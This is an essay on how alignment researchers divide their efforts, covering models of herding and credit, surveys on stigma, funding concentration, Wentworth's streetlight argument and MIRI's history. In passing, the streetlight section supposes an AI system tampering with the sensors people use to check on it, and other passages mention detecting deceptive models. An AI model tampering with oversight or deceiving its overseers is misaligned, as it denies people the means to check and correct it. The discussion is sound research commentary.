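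Whether to divide the group at all depends on how quickly the benefit of adding researchers shrinks. If each new person removes a tenth of the remaining gap instead of half, so that 0.9 replaces 0.5 in both formulas, the best plan is to put all ten on A. Nobody has measured how quickly the benefit shrinks for alignment agendas. Arb Research has roughly estimated how many people work on each, but not how much one more would add.

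The benefit of dividing researchers also depends on how the methods' failures are related. Kitcher assumed that at most one method could succeed, which gives the six–four split a 78% chance of success. If the methods are independent, the chance is 67%. If B could succeed only when A did, working on B would add nothing. Alignment agendas may share assumptions, for example that experiments on today's models show how later ones will behave. If such an assumption is false, the agendas that share it could fail together, and spreading researchers among them would provide less protection than it seems to.

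Finally, these calculations assume that one success is enough. Making a very capable AI system safe may require several things to work, such as a good training method and a reliable way to detect when it has failed. If both A and B had to succeed, the best split would be five people on each, and putting everyone on A would guarantee failure.

### Rewards for coming first

In science, most of the credit for a discovery goes to whoever makes it first. Strevens (2003), in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, argues that this rule helps distribute researchers efficiently among projects. The rule suits science especially well because society gains little from discovering the same thing twice.

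Small changes to the credit rule can change the result. In the example above, everyone whose method succeeded earned credit. Suppose instead that only the first method to succeed earns credit, and that each is equally likely to be first if both succeed. Method B is now less attractive, because A will often succeed first. The group settles at nine on A and one on B, and its chance of success falls to 63.9%. This example is not Strevens's own model, but it shows we can't assume that competition for credit will produce a good split.

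These models also depend on researchers knowing a great deal. Two key assumptions of Kitcher's and Strevens's models are that scientists know which projects their colleagues have chosen and how likely each project is to succeed. In *Division of Cognitive Labor*, the philosopher Michael Weisberg reports that he and Ryan Muldoon slightly relaxed both assumptions and got qualitatively different behaviour. It is fairly realistic to assume that alignment researchers know what their colleagues are working on, because the field is small, but not that they know each project's chance of success, given how little safety researchers agreed about proposals in the TASTE experiment.

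Kitcher also assumed that everyone could recognise a correct answer once someone found it. Romero (2017), in *Novelty vs. Replicability*, similarly objects that the case for the priority rule depends on findings being replicable. Many published findings aren't, and the rule discourages people from checking them because coming second earns little credit. This is a serious problem for alignment, because if a method appears to work and nobody earns credit for testing it again, other researchers may abandon alternatives that they still need. Strevens (2013), in *Herding and the quest for credit*, also investigates ways in which the priority rule might fall short.

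### How long should a field keep its options open?

Dividing researchers among approaches is useful only if the field eventually adopts the best one. The philosopher Kevin Zollman studied this with the example of stomach ulcers. In 1954 the gastroenterologist Palmer examined samples from more than 1,000 patients, found no bacteria living in their stomachs, and persuaded most researchers to give up the theory that bacteria cause ulcers. But he had used a stain that shows these bacteria poorly. The theory did not regain support until the 1980s, and its champions, Robin Warren and Barry Marshall, won a Nobel Prize in 2005.

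In Zollman's 2007 model, doctors know that an old drug works half the time, but not whether a new one is slightly better or slightly worse. In each round, every doctor gives their preferred drug to 1,000 patients, sees the results of the colleagues they are connected to, and updates their beliefs by Bayes' theorem. If the new drug is better but all the doctors come to prefer the old one, they stop learning about the new one and never correct their mistake.

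In Zollman's model, doctors who shared more results reached agreement faster but were more often wrong. An unlucky run of results can put the whole group off a new drug if everyone sees it. If the doctors form a ring in which each sees only two neighbours' results, some of them will probably keep trying the drug. Making the doctors stubborn has the same effect. But when Zollman combined stubbornness with limited communication in a later model, the groups often still disagreed after 10,000 rounds. He concluded that a field needs "transient" diversity, which lasts long enough to prevent a hasty mistake and then ends.

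The advice to share less is not as reliable as the advice to keep options open. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) tests the model with a wider range of numbers. Zollman had assumed that the new drug worked 50.1% of the time. At that rate, it succeeds with fewer than half the patients in about 46% of 1,000-patient trials, so misleading results are common. With ten doctors and a success rate of 51%, the ring's advantage over the fully connected group was less than two percentage points, and at 52.5% it had disappeared. With 100 doctors and the original rate, the ring was always right and the fully connected group was right 99.12% of the time. However, the ring took an average of 1,977 rounds to agree, while the fully connected group took 20.

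Limiting communication therefore helps only when a problem is hard, meaning that there are few researchers, little data and options that are almost equally good. Rosenstock and colleagues point out that even then, researchers can do better by sharing everything but continuing to explore both options, or by requiring more evidence before they abandon one. Zollman (2025), reviewing this field, describes the relationship between networks and beliefs as quite complex, with only a few general lessons.

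Alignment looks like one of the hard cases, since it has few researchers and little decisive data. But the doctors in Zollman's model directly measure the outcome they care about, whether patients recover, while alignment researchers mostly rely on proxy measures. If a proxy is misleading, keeping options open for longer won't help by itself, because more data will only make researchers more confident in the wrong answer.

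### When a false paradigm can survive

In Zollman's model, a field stays wrong because it stops collecting evidence, but a field can also stay wrong because of whom it hires. Akerlof and Michaillat (2018), in *Persistence of false paradigms in low-power sciences*, model a science with two paradigms, a true one and a false one that describes reality less well. Tenured scientists decide which younger scientists get tenure, and they favour candidates who share their paradigm. The "power" of the hiring process is the probability that it would reject a follower of the false paradigm without this favouritism. If power is low, the false paradigm may prevail, and the science can then move to the true one only if power increases.

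A simplified example shows how this can happen. Suppose that 10% of tenured scientists follow the true paradigm, that every tenured scientist trains one student in their own paradigm, and that a randomly chosen tenured scientist assesses each student. The evidence leads assessors to reject 20% of students who follow the false paradigm and none who follow the true one. Assessors also reject 30% of the remaining students whose paradigm differs from their own. In that case 73% of the true paradigm's students get jobs, compared with 78% of the false paradigm's, so the true paradigm's share shrinks. If better evidence leads assessors to reject 30% of the false paradigm's students instead of 20%, only 68% of those students get jobs, and the true paradigm's share grows.

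The true paradigm's initial share of jobs also matters. With the weaker evidence, it would grow if it began with at least 19% of them. So a false paradigm could survive simply because it came first. In *The Persistence of False Paradigms in Low-Power Sciences*, Michaillat contrasts this result with the common belief that scarce evidence slows the adoption of better theories but does not prevent it.

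Akerlof and Michaillat say that historical cases suggest two causes of low power, a lack of evidence and a reluctance to use the evidence available. The first clearly applies to much of alignment. No one has tested whether, or how much, alignment researchers favour their own camp when they hire. The model may also exaggerate how closed the field is. Someone with an unusual agenda can look for a sympathetic funder or start a new organisation, and a researcher can work on two agendas at once.

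### Review before and after the work

Kevin Gross and Carl Bergstrom argued in 2021 that researchers choose different questions depending on whether others will judge the proposal or the finished work. Researchers judged on finished work can earn credit by proving something their colleagues doubted, but those judged on proposals must first persuade the doubters that the work is worth funding.

Suppose a researcher is 80% sure of a claim that colleagues think is only 10% likely, and an experiment can settle it. The colleagues' confidence will rise by 90 percentage points if the claim is true and fall by 10 if it is false. The researcher expects their opinion to change by an average of 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 10, or 74 points, while the colleagues expect 0.1 × 90 + 0.9 × 10, or 18. Testing a second claim, which everyone thinks is 50% likely, will change opinion by 50 points whatever the result. A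 researcher who seeks credit for surprising results will therefore test the first claim, while a funding committee that also wants surprising results but shares the colleagues' views will choose the second.

The committee may be right, since some people with unpopular opinions are overconfident. But if researchers can get money only through proposals, they will have few chances to show that the committee is wrong. One remedy is to pay people for what they have already achieved and let them choose their next project. This requires results that a committee can judge, so it suits experimental alignment work better than conceptual work.

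In 2019, Shahar Avin published a simulation of how a central funder affects research. Simulated scientists explored a landscape in which each place was an approach and its height was the approach's importance. A funder that always supports the most promising proposals sends scientists toward hills they can already see. On large landscapes, funding that included some random choice did significantly better than choosing by peer review.

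Random choice gives some of the money to proposals that reviewers correctly thought were poor. It therefore makes most sense when reviewers can't tell which of the plausible proposals are best. The NeurIPS experiments suggest that reviewers have this problem with conference papers. Nobody knows how large alignment's landscape is, or whether its best approaches are close to the ones people already work on. A researcher who believes that current agendas are nearly right should give less weight to Avin's result than one who thinks the field has barely started.

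### When everyone gets advice from the same AI

AI systems could become a new kind of central influence if many researchers consult the same one. Fazelpour and colleagues simulated communities of 100 researchers, each with a plan of 20 yes-or-no decisions. How well one decision works depends on several of the others, so a change that improves one researcher's plan may worsen another's. In each round, a researcher may copy a more successful colleague, try changing one decision, or consult an AI system about the 10 decisions that involve computation. Researchers adopt a change only if it improves their plan.

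In the first version, the AI system advised everyone to copy the computational decisions of the community's best researcher. This reduced the variety of plans by 25% on average. The advice still helped if the computational decisions were only loosely connected to the other ten decisions and researchers did not consult the system too often. If the two halves of the plan were closely connected, the advice barely helped, and heavy use did harm. When researchers could explore most of the decisions themselves, the system often improved their plans quickly at first, but they ended up with worse plans than researchers in communities without AI.

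Making the system choose at random among the top tenth of researchers did not solve the problem, because advice taken from another researcher's plan could still be wrong for the person who asked. Advice based on each person's whole plan worked much better, and at low rates of use it kept as much variety as there was without AI, or slightly more. But that version of the system had complete information about every plan and the exact effect of each change, which no real system can have.

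Choices in alignment are often closely connected. For instance, whether a method for detecting deception is worth developing depends on what researchers expect future models to be like and what they would do after catching a deceptive one. Uniform advice did worst when choices were connected in this way. The simulated researchers could also see at once whether a suggestion had improved their plan, which alignment researchers cannot do. Fazelpour and colleagues expect bad advice to do much more damage when people cannot judge it for themselves and discover the harm only later.

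## Surveys, testimony and funding records on stigma and careers in alignment

Theoretical models can show that sensible researchers might herd, but they can't show whether people in alignment do so, or whether those who refuse suffer for it. Evidence on that comes from memoirs, surveys and lists of grants. Much of it concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do practically any cognitive task a person can, because most early warnings about AI risk were about AGI.

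### Ridicule in the 2010s

David Krueger joined Bengio's laboratory at the University of Montreal in 2013, already worried that AI might cause human extinction. He expected that the experts would have good reasons not to worry, would look forward to machines replacing people, or would not have thought about it. He recalls that they mostly had not thought about it. When a labmate asked over drinks what would follow superhuman AI, Krueger answered that it would "eat the earth", and everyone looked at him as if he were crazy.

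The argument became public after the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014. Bengio went on Canadian radio to play down the worries and posted the interview to the laboratory's mailing list. Krueger replied that he agreed more with the alarmists. The discussion ran to 66 replies, 21 by Krueger and 11 by Bengio. Krueger remembers Bengio arguing that whales have bigger brains than people and are not superintelligent. Krueger says that at first almost everyone he spoke to about the risk mocked him or accused him of fear-mongering.

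Students in this laboratory had once feared that reviewers would reject their papers on neural networks, so having faced their field's contempt does not seem to make people more willing to consider the next unpopular idea. But the professor argued with Krueger, then a master's student, over 11 replies rather than shunning him, and Krueger does not report losing a place, a paper or a grant. His story is better evidence of ridicule than of damage to careers. It may understate that damage, though, because people whom ridicule drove out of the field are less likely to write about it.

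Shane Legg told TIME in 2023 that he used to bring up AGI and its risks when interviewing applicants to DeepMind, because many people found the subject "completely bonkers" and he wanted to see how they coped. In 2011 he estimated a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2028. He said Hinton and Bengio both thought this was crazy until they changed their minds in 2023.

In 2022 Rob Bensinger, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, collected reasons why machine learning researchers avoided discussing AGI safety, including the feeling that it was somebody else's job. A reader who had worked in a big technology company's AI laboratory added that raising it even over lunch had been a faux pas, because it distracted people from their work, implied that the work was harmful, and marked the speaker as belonging to an online community that many colleagues disliked. Michael Page, who had worked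 at OpenAI, confirmed that extinction risk was not widely discussed even there, although worry about it was part of the reason the company was founded. Another reader suggested that researchers avoided the subject because the arguments were not very strong, and that the arguments looked widely accepted only because the people who found them convincing were the ones who kept discussing them.

### What researchers believed, and what they thought colleagues believed

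Testimony of this kind comes from people who felt like outsiders, and they may have misjudged how alone they were. In *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) tested for this kind of misjudgment in natural language processing (NLP), the study of how computers handle human language. In May and June 2022 they asked researchers whether they agreed with a series of statements, then had them guess what share of their colleagues would agree. The team worried that a junior researcher might avoid an important topic, wrongly believing that the community did not value it.

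| Statement | Share who agreed | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling up existing techniques will be enough to solve practically any important problem in NLP | 17% | 47% |
| The field focuses too much on scale | 72% | 58% |
| The field focuses too much on benchmarks | 88% | 65% |
| Most recent research on explainable models is on the wrong track | 50% | 36% |
| Researchers should draw more on other disciplines | 82% | 53% |

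Respondents' guesses about the field's views were furthest off on scaling, by 30 percentage points. Sceptics of scaling were a large majority but thought they were about half the field. Respondents who were completely confident in their guesses had the largest average error.

On AGI, by contrast, respondents guessed their colleagues' views fairly accurately. About 58% agreed that understanding AGI and its risks should be a significant priority for NLP researchers, and 57% agreed that recent work was a significant step toward AGI. The guesses were close to both figures. So by 2022, at least, any silence about AGI was not due to researchers wrongly believing that nobody else cared. More than a third (36%) thought it plausible that decisions by AI systems could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. Some who disagreed commented that they would have accepted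 a milder wording.

These figures have two weaknesses as evidence about stigma. The 327 qualifying respondents were only about 5% of the researchers Michael and colleagues wanted to reach. Most worked in the United States, which was heavily overrepresented, and more than a third had heard of the survey through Twitter. More importantly, nobody asked whether talking or writing about these subjects had bad consequences. Even if most researchers privately hold an opinion, each may still expect to suffer for voicing it at work.

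In the 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, about three quarters of respondents doubted that scaling current approaches would produce AGI. Press coverage such as TechSpot's *Most AI researchers doubt scaling current systems alone* presented this as the opinion of 475 researchers. But respondents could choose which themes to answer, so the figure may come from a smaller group with a special interest in AGI. Only 31% answered the questions about robots and other AI with a body. About a third seem to have answered those on ethics and safety, since most of the percentages there match whole numbers of people out of 160.

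In both surveys, researchers doubted the approach that was getting most of the money, so it is hard to say which side was stigmatized. Progress since 2022 has supported the view of the 17% more than their colleagues would have expected, though the developers of today's language models added new training methods as well as scale.

### The case for keeping quiet

Some of the reluctance was a reasonable response to the failure of grand forecasts about expert systems and the Fifth Generation project. AAAI (2025), in the report that accompanied its survey, recalls that the field went through several "winters" after promising too much, and that other computer scientists often viewed it with suspicion. Before deep learning succeeded, many machine learning researchers would not call their work artificial intelligence. They learned not to speculate about the future and left that to philosophers such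 as Bostrom.

A sceptic in 2013 also had little to test. No existing program came close to the systems that people like Krueger feared, and the arguments rested largely on thought experiments. When Hinton and Bengio changed their minds a decade later, they had seen language models do things that few had expected so soon. Their earlier doubts about timing may have been reasonable given what they knew. The lack of evidence does not excuse the whales, and it is a weaker excuse for neglecting the risk than for doubting the timing, because research that might take decades has to start before the danger is close.

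In a 2025 *Position* paper, Borhane Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that researchers should stop treating AGI as the "north-star goal" of their field. In their view, talk of AGI creates an illusion of agreement about goals, encourages bad science and hides the value judgements involved in choosing a goal. They want researchers to set more specific goals, pursue several worthwhile ones by different approaches, and include more disciplines and communities. Many respondents to the AAAI survey seem to share their priorities. *Teun van der Weij's Shortform* reports that 77% put designing systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits ahead of pursuing AGI directly.

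This is a good argument against organising a whole science around a vague word. It is a weaker argument against studying the dangers of AGI, because companies are trying to build AGI whether or not academics approve. A researcher could accept every recommendation in the paper and still think somebody should work out how to control what those companies produce.

Caution about forecasts also seems to have made people too quick to dismiss particular methods. AAAI says that even five years before its report, most AI researchers would have laughed at the idea of guiding a leading AI system with an English sentence, such as an instruction to answer like a wise and peaceful person such as Gandhi. Developers now do this routinely. The report adds that such methods are still extremely brittle, so doubts about how far one can rely on them may yet prove justified.

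### Publication, fellowships and pay

The available figures suggest that alignment is not having the trouble attracting and keeping people that we would expect if stigma still shaped careers in the field. Longterm Wiki's *Coefficient Giving* reports that MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers with experienced mentors, takes more than 100 scholars a year, and that 78% of its alumni do alignment work. It also reports that Anthropic's Fellows Program pays $2,100 a week, an annual rate of about $109,000, and that more than 40% of fellows went on to full-time jobs. These figures are second-hand, and programmes have good reason to advertise their successes.

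A career outside the main organisations looked much more precarious, at least until recently. In 2023 Joseph Bloom had been an independent researcher for six months when a $25,000 grant paid for six more. He built widely used software for studying the inside of neural networks and now leads a team at Britain's AI Security Institute. The same year Rob Long, an expert on whether AI systems could be conscious, was unsure whether even to ask AI companies for a desk and access to their models. A grant of $7,200 let him spend five weeks on research instead of applying for jobs. Both stories come from Manifund's *Regranting in 2026*, which uses them to raise money for more grants, so they are selected from its best results.

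There is less evidence on publication. The NLP survey mentions a junior researcher who avoids a topic for fear of reviewers, but only as a hypothetical example, and nobody seems to have counted how many alignment papers reviewers rejected because of their subject. Competition for staff has clearly changed. In *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of AI safety, says it encourages the organisations it supports to pay higher salaries "to compete for top talent".

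Good pay removes one obstacle but creates a new pressure. A fellowship of a few months rewards projects that can show results in that time, and someone who wants a job afterward will naturally choose a project that the employer understands. People who complain about incentives in alignment now say that the field rewards the wrong work, and rarely that the field as a whole is disreputable.

### The streetlight argument

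The best-known complaint is John Wentworth's *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), which opens with the joke about a drunk who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because that is where the light is. Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, thinks most people in the field do the same, working on problems where progress is easy to see and neglecting the ones that might decide whether humanity survives. In the post, he discusses how this could have happened. He does not try to prove that it has, and refers doubters to earlier essays.

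His main explanation involves two imaginary newcomers. Alice spends a few months on "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows even when the evidence people can see is misleading. She comes to understand why it is hard, correctly concludes that she is getting nowhere, and moves to another field. Bob works on debate, in which AI systems argue with each other in front of a judge. He produces small but tangible results, although nobody can easily measure whether they make anyone safer. He feels that he is making progress and carries on, and funders keep paying him.

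The effect could be very strong. Suppose that 1,000 newcomers divide equally between a hard problem, where 5% can show a result by the end of a grant, and an easy one, where 80% can. Funders renew only the grants that produced a result. After one round, 25 people are left on the hard problem and 400 on the easy one. After two rounds, about one is left on the hard problem and 320 on the easy one. This happens even though nobody has been lazy or dishonest and each funder's rule looks sensible. But Wentworth himself points out that the same thing would happen if the easy problem were the right one to study.

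He applies the same reasoning to companies. In his example, the head of an AI company wants to build AGI first, needs a safety strategy, and meets two thinkers. One thinker's theory implies that racing to AGI is incompatible with safety, while the other's can, with a generous reading, be taken as allowing the race. The company adopts the more convenient theory, then simplifies it until it is even more convenient.

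Wentworth doubts that selection explains everything, because he thinks many newcomers turn to easy problems before any funder has judged them. He imagines a third researcher, Carol, who notices that an AI system might tamper with the sensors people use to check on it. She briefly wonders how to solve the problem without trusting the sensors, sees nowhere to start, and turns to an easier version. She may then justify the change by saying that the easier version is a useful step, or that future AI systems will handle the rest. Wentworth blames recruitment through university effective altruism clubs, whose members he considers too inexperienced to know where to start on the hardest problems. He would rather recruit people with about the skill of a postdoctoral physicist and let them form a community mostly separate from the existing field.

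The flinching model is much weaker than the selection model. Wentworth says that someone who flinches will always find a justification, and will find another if you argue them out of the first. Nothing Carol says could then count in her favour, even if her easier problem is a useful step. The testimony also conflicts. One researcher replied that people in alignment win praise for pointing out new difficulties, which would be odd if everyone were flinching from them. Another insisted that several years earlier colleagues had said openly that the real problems were too hard and that they had to eat. One could at least test the selection model by comparing how often funders renew grants for work of similar quality on hard and easy problems, but nobody appears to have done so.

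Critics also defended choosing easy problems. A reviewer who gave *The Field of AI Alignment* a score of minus four argued that much of what Wentworth calls streetlighting is a correct preference for problems people can make progress on. If one problem is ten times as important as another, but a year's work is a hundred times less likely to solve it, the less important problem is the better choice. The same reviewer said Wentworth was wrong about the technical background of MATS scholars, and suspected that he was mostly complaining that other people's taste differed from his. An organiser of ILIAD, a theory conference that Wentworth had praised, called blanket dismissals of mainstream work silly, though he too considered mathematical approaches neglected.

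This defence works for an individual researcher but less well for a whole field. In Kitcher's model, a long shot can deserve a few researchers even when everyone agrees it is unlikely to succeed. The defence also assumes that researchers have weighed a problem's importance against its difficulty. Someone who chooses an easy problem without asking what the result would be good for is still making the streetlight mistake, even if the result turns out to be useful.

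In another reply, the alignment researcher Leo Gao observed that in many fields most work is bad, often predictably so, and that a few people do good work anyway. If so, the weakness of most alignment research would not show that anything unusual had gone wrong. One person who shared Wentworth's worries conceded that the field would eventually solve the real problems by working on easy ones, but thought it would take far too long. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether the field has time to wait for a few good people to emerge from the crowd, which it could do with fifty years but might not be able to do with five.

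### Who pays for the work

Any selection effect from funding depends on who the funders are. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest compiled in mid-2026, estimates how much the main philanthropic funders give. Its estimates cover AI safety as a whole, including policy and training programmes, so only part of the money goes to alignment research.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Staff working on AI safety |
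|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion | 70 |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million | 13 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million | 8 |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million | 8 |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million | 2 |
| OpenAI Foundation | nothing | $250 million | 2 |

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025, gets most of its money from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna. It supplied nearly three quarters of the digest's total, which also includes several smaller funders, in 2025 and should supply about 56% in 2026. Between those years, the chance that two randomly chosen dollars came from the same funder falls from about 54% to 38%. Philanthropic funding is becoming less concentrated, but it is still very concentrated by the standards of most sciences. The figures are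 rough because the compiler extrapolated some from half a year's giving, and money that passes through two funders may be counted twice.

Funding for AI safety has grown greatly. Longterm Wiki puts Open Philanthropy's spending on it in 2023 at about $46 million. In 2026 the same funder, now called Coefficient Giving, approved $160 million for a single organisation, Resolution, led by the alignment researcher Geoffrey Irving. That is more than all the other funders in the digest combined gave in 2025. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million is certain and the other $52 million depends on its hiring and its need for computing power. Resolution will use a small part of the money to support research elsewhere. It has only one large funder for now, and hopes to find others once it has shown some success.

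Coefficient Giving cites urgency as its reason for such large grants. It says it wants to give generously to teams it believes in, and that it has shortened its investigations to decide faster. It also has too few people to judge how to spend its money. One of its grantmakers writes in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that dozens of philanthropists hope to spend tens of billions of dollars in the next several years, but that most of this spending depends on a tiny number of advisers. A new recruit would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year. The digest's figures for the OpenAI Foundation work out to $125 million per staff member.

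So a few dozen people decide which alignment ideas get a serious trial. They may be very good at it, but the NeurIPS experiments suggest that a different few dozen experts might choose quite differently. If Coefficient Giving turns a researcher down, they cannot easily find another funder with as much money.

Funders can also concentrate on one type of work. An analysis cited in Longterm Wiki's *All Source Checks* found that 68% of the $28 million in technical safety grants Open Philanthropy recorded for 2024 went to evaluations and benchmarks, which test what models can do and how they behave. Such tests produce visible results quickly, which fits the streetlight argument. But they also help governments and companies decide whether a model is safe to release, and Open Philanthropy had invited proposals for benchmarks, so the share may reflect its plans for that period as much as its taste.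 In 2025 it announced a $40 million programme covering eight research areas.

### When a funder withdraws

In 2024 Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, stopped supporting several smaller areas that Open Philanthropy had funded, including the possible moral status of AI systems. Moskovitz explained that controversial grants took up his attention and hurt his reputation, on top of the money he gave. This is the clearest example of stigma in the funding record, because such grants hurt a donor's reputation whether or not the research is good. The decision was also reasonable, since nobody is obliged to risk their reputation for every worthwhile cause.

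Mainstream alignment research kept its support and soon received far more, but one researcher expected the decision to have a chilling effect beyond the areas concerned. This is plausible because an organisation that depends on one donor has reason to avoid anything that might embarrass the donor, though no one has measured how often such avoidance happened.

Having more than one funder helped work on AI welfare continue after the largest donor found the subject too burdensome, because smaller donors had different tastes. Long founded Eleos AI, which studies the welfare of AI systems, about a year after his small grant. It has since raised more than $2 million from funders including Macroscopic and Longview, and Anthropic commissioned it to assess the welfare of one of Anthropic's models.

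Some funders look for work that others overlook. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mainly distributes the money of Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, has several recommenders judge applications separately, so one recommender's strong support can count for more than mild approval from the whole group. It recommended grants to 89 organisations in 2025, and *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* estimates that 86% of the money went to AI. Manifund gives budgets to individual researchers, who can make grants within days. Its average grant in 2025 was about $26,000, compared with about $1.8 million at Coefficient Giving. Coefficient Giving also appeals for founders to take on problems "that no one owns" in *Project Tailwind*.

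Manifund argues that many people's first $100,000 of grants will do more good than a professional's last $100,000. Its best example is a 2023 grant of $143,000 to Timaeus, a new research group that later merged with Resolution. Manifund treats Coefficient Giving's $160 million as if it were an investor's valuation of a start-up, and so values the resulting stake at $7.6 million, more than it has spent on all such grants. This shows that Manifund supported the work before a larger funder came to like it, but not that the research works. Calling the grant a success on those grounds is another case of eigen-evaluation.

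### Money from governments and AI companies

Governments have begun to fund alignment research too. In July 2025 Britain's AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project, a £15 million fund. Its partners included Anthropic, Amazon's cloud computing business and CIFAR, the Canadian institute that had supported neural networks when few others would. The fund is small compared with Coefficient Giving's funding, but a public body can support research that would embarrass a private donor, though it also has reason to avoid research that would embarrass itself.

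The newest philanthropic money comes largely from the AI companies. The OpenAI Foundation owns a large stake in OpenAI, and many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI plan to give away some of their shares. Stan (2026) pointed out in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that the next wave of safety funding depended on the two companies' stock market listings. Anthropic has since gone public. Some groups waiting for this money investigate the companies it comes from. Redwood Research, for instance, which runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, examined an incident involving OpenAI's AI agents.

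Having more donors does not necessarily mean having more independent sources of funding. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz, like employees of AI companies, are heavily invested in AI. One estimate collected by Chen gave a 10% chance that the value of AI companies would fall by 80% within two years. If that happened, most of the field's funders could become poorer at once, so a research group with five such donors would be less secure than it looked. Donors who owe their wealth to the same few companies may also share beliefs about which kinds of safety work are reasonable, though that is harder to establish.

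### Concentration is not herding

None of these figures shows that funders herd, because a single rich donor can dominate a field without paying attention to anyone else, and several donors can support the same group for good independent reasons. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among the backers of one research organisation. From the announcement, each could have examined the organisation's work and liked it, or the later funders could have been reassured by the earlier ones.

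To distinguish herding from independent agreement, we would need to know what each funder thought before it learned of the others' decisions, and whether it then changed its mind without seeing anything new about the research. Funders could record this fairly easily by having their staff score applications privately first, but none seems to have published such records. For now, the data show that funding is concentrated, and herding is a reasonable suspicion.

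Alex Turner, who has worked on alignment for years, has described what looks like herding among researchers. He wrote that he had several times seemed to persuade someone of a claim and its implications, but they still rejected the unpopular conclusion. He also thought that "taking ideas seriously" often meant adopting the goals of powerful people in the community. Deference could explain this, but people may also reasonably suspect a mistaken premise when a persuasive argument leads to a strange conclusion, and Turner was only moderately confident in his reading.

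### What alignment researchers think of their field

In 2024 AE Studio, a software company that also does alignment research, published a survey of more than 100 alignment researchers. Most respondents did not think the field was on track to solve alignment before AGI arrived. If researchers chose their agendas only because they believed in them, one would expect more of them to think the agendas would succeed.

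However, these answers may have an innocent explanation, since a researcher can believe that an agenda is the best available and still expect it to fail or to succeed too late. The survey does not show that other approaches would do better. AE Studio also has an interest in the answer, because it specialises in approaches it considers neglected and believes that researchers have explored only a small part of what is possible. People who responded may have been more dissatisfied than those who did not.

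Nobody has yet compared a broad sample's opinions on rival alignment agendas with its guesses about everyone else's, as Michael and colleagues did for NLP. CaML, a small research group, took a step in that direction in 2026 with *Community polls on alignment controversies II*. It had found that people had very different impressions of where the alignment community stood, so it put a series of contested statements to a panel of 15 researchers and to anyone else who wished to answer. It plans to compare the two sets of responses. One reader declined to take part, saying the statements were so vague that his answers could range from strong disagreement to strong agreement depending on how one defined the terms.

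## How alignment agendas have risen, fallen and returned

Most alignment agendas are less than fifteen years old, and none has a record as long as that of neural networks. Still, several have lost their best-known supporters, and one that people long thought impractical has become much more practical. Some of these changes happened because of experiments, and others because researchers revised their expectations about what kind of AI would arrive, or how soon. Such revisions can lead researchers to leave an agenda even when nobody has shown that its ideas were wrong.

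### Agent foundations and MIRI's bet

Agent foundations is the mathematical study of idealised agents. Its questions include how an agent should reason about a world that it is part of, and when it would let people switch it off. Its supporters think that defining an aligned AI precisely requires answering such questions.

One well-known result concerns two programs playing the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate. Each program can read the other's code, and cooperates only if it can prove that the other will. It looks as if each would wait for the other forever. But by Löb's theorem, a formal system that can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" can also prove P:

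1. Let P be the statement that both programs cooperate.
2. If P is provable, each program will find a proof that the other cooperates. Each will then cooperate, which makes P true.
3. Anyone can prove step 2 from the programs' code.
4. By Löb's theorem, P is therefore provable. Both programs find the proof and cooperate.

Neither program cooperates unconditionally, since each defects against a program that always defects. The result is elegant, but it requires readable code and a lot of time to search for proofs. Today's AI systems are neural networks with billions of weights, and nobody can prove anything comparable about them.

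This work was done mainly at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has changed direction several times. In a strategy update, MIRI recalls that its founders set out in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, assuming that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. One of them, Eliezer Yudkowsky, decided that this assumption was completely wrong, and MIRI turned to alignment in about 2003. It made agent foundations its focus in 2013.

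A MIRI staff member later accepted that the institute had bet against deep learning in two ways. Yudkowsky had not expected neural networks to master Go. MIRI also believed that people could not align deep networks, so it looked for other kinds of AI that would be easier to align, which it thought would probably fail but was worth trying. Yudkowsky's forecast was wrong, but the success of neural networks has not refuted MIRI's belief about alignment, because a network can be excellent at Go or programming and still be impossible to align once it is far more capable. The wrong forecast did make MIRI's research less useful, since a safer design does little good if every company builds deep networks instead.

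In 2017 MIRI began a second research programme that involved much more engineering, and by 2020 its leaders said the programme had "largely failed". MIRI kept the research private by default, for fear of helping others build dangerous AI. That was a principled choice, but it means outsiders can't tell whether the ideas were bad or only lacked something they needed.

Expectations about when AGI would arrive then changed. In a poll of most MIRI researchers in autumn 2023, the median forecast was nine years away. GPT-4 had impressed some of them more than they expected, and politicians had proved more willing to listen. MIRI put policy and public communication ahead of research, though staff member Lisa Thiergart dissented, arguing that research was still what it did best. In June 2024, MIRI (2024) announced that the Agent Foundations team would leave, explaining that Yudkowsky and Nate Soares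 had grown "increasingly pessimistic about this type of work yielding significant results" in time. By the end of the year, MIRI considered an extinction-level catastrophe extremely likely unless governments suspended the development of the most advanced AI.

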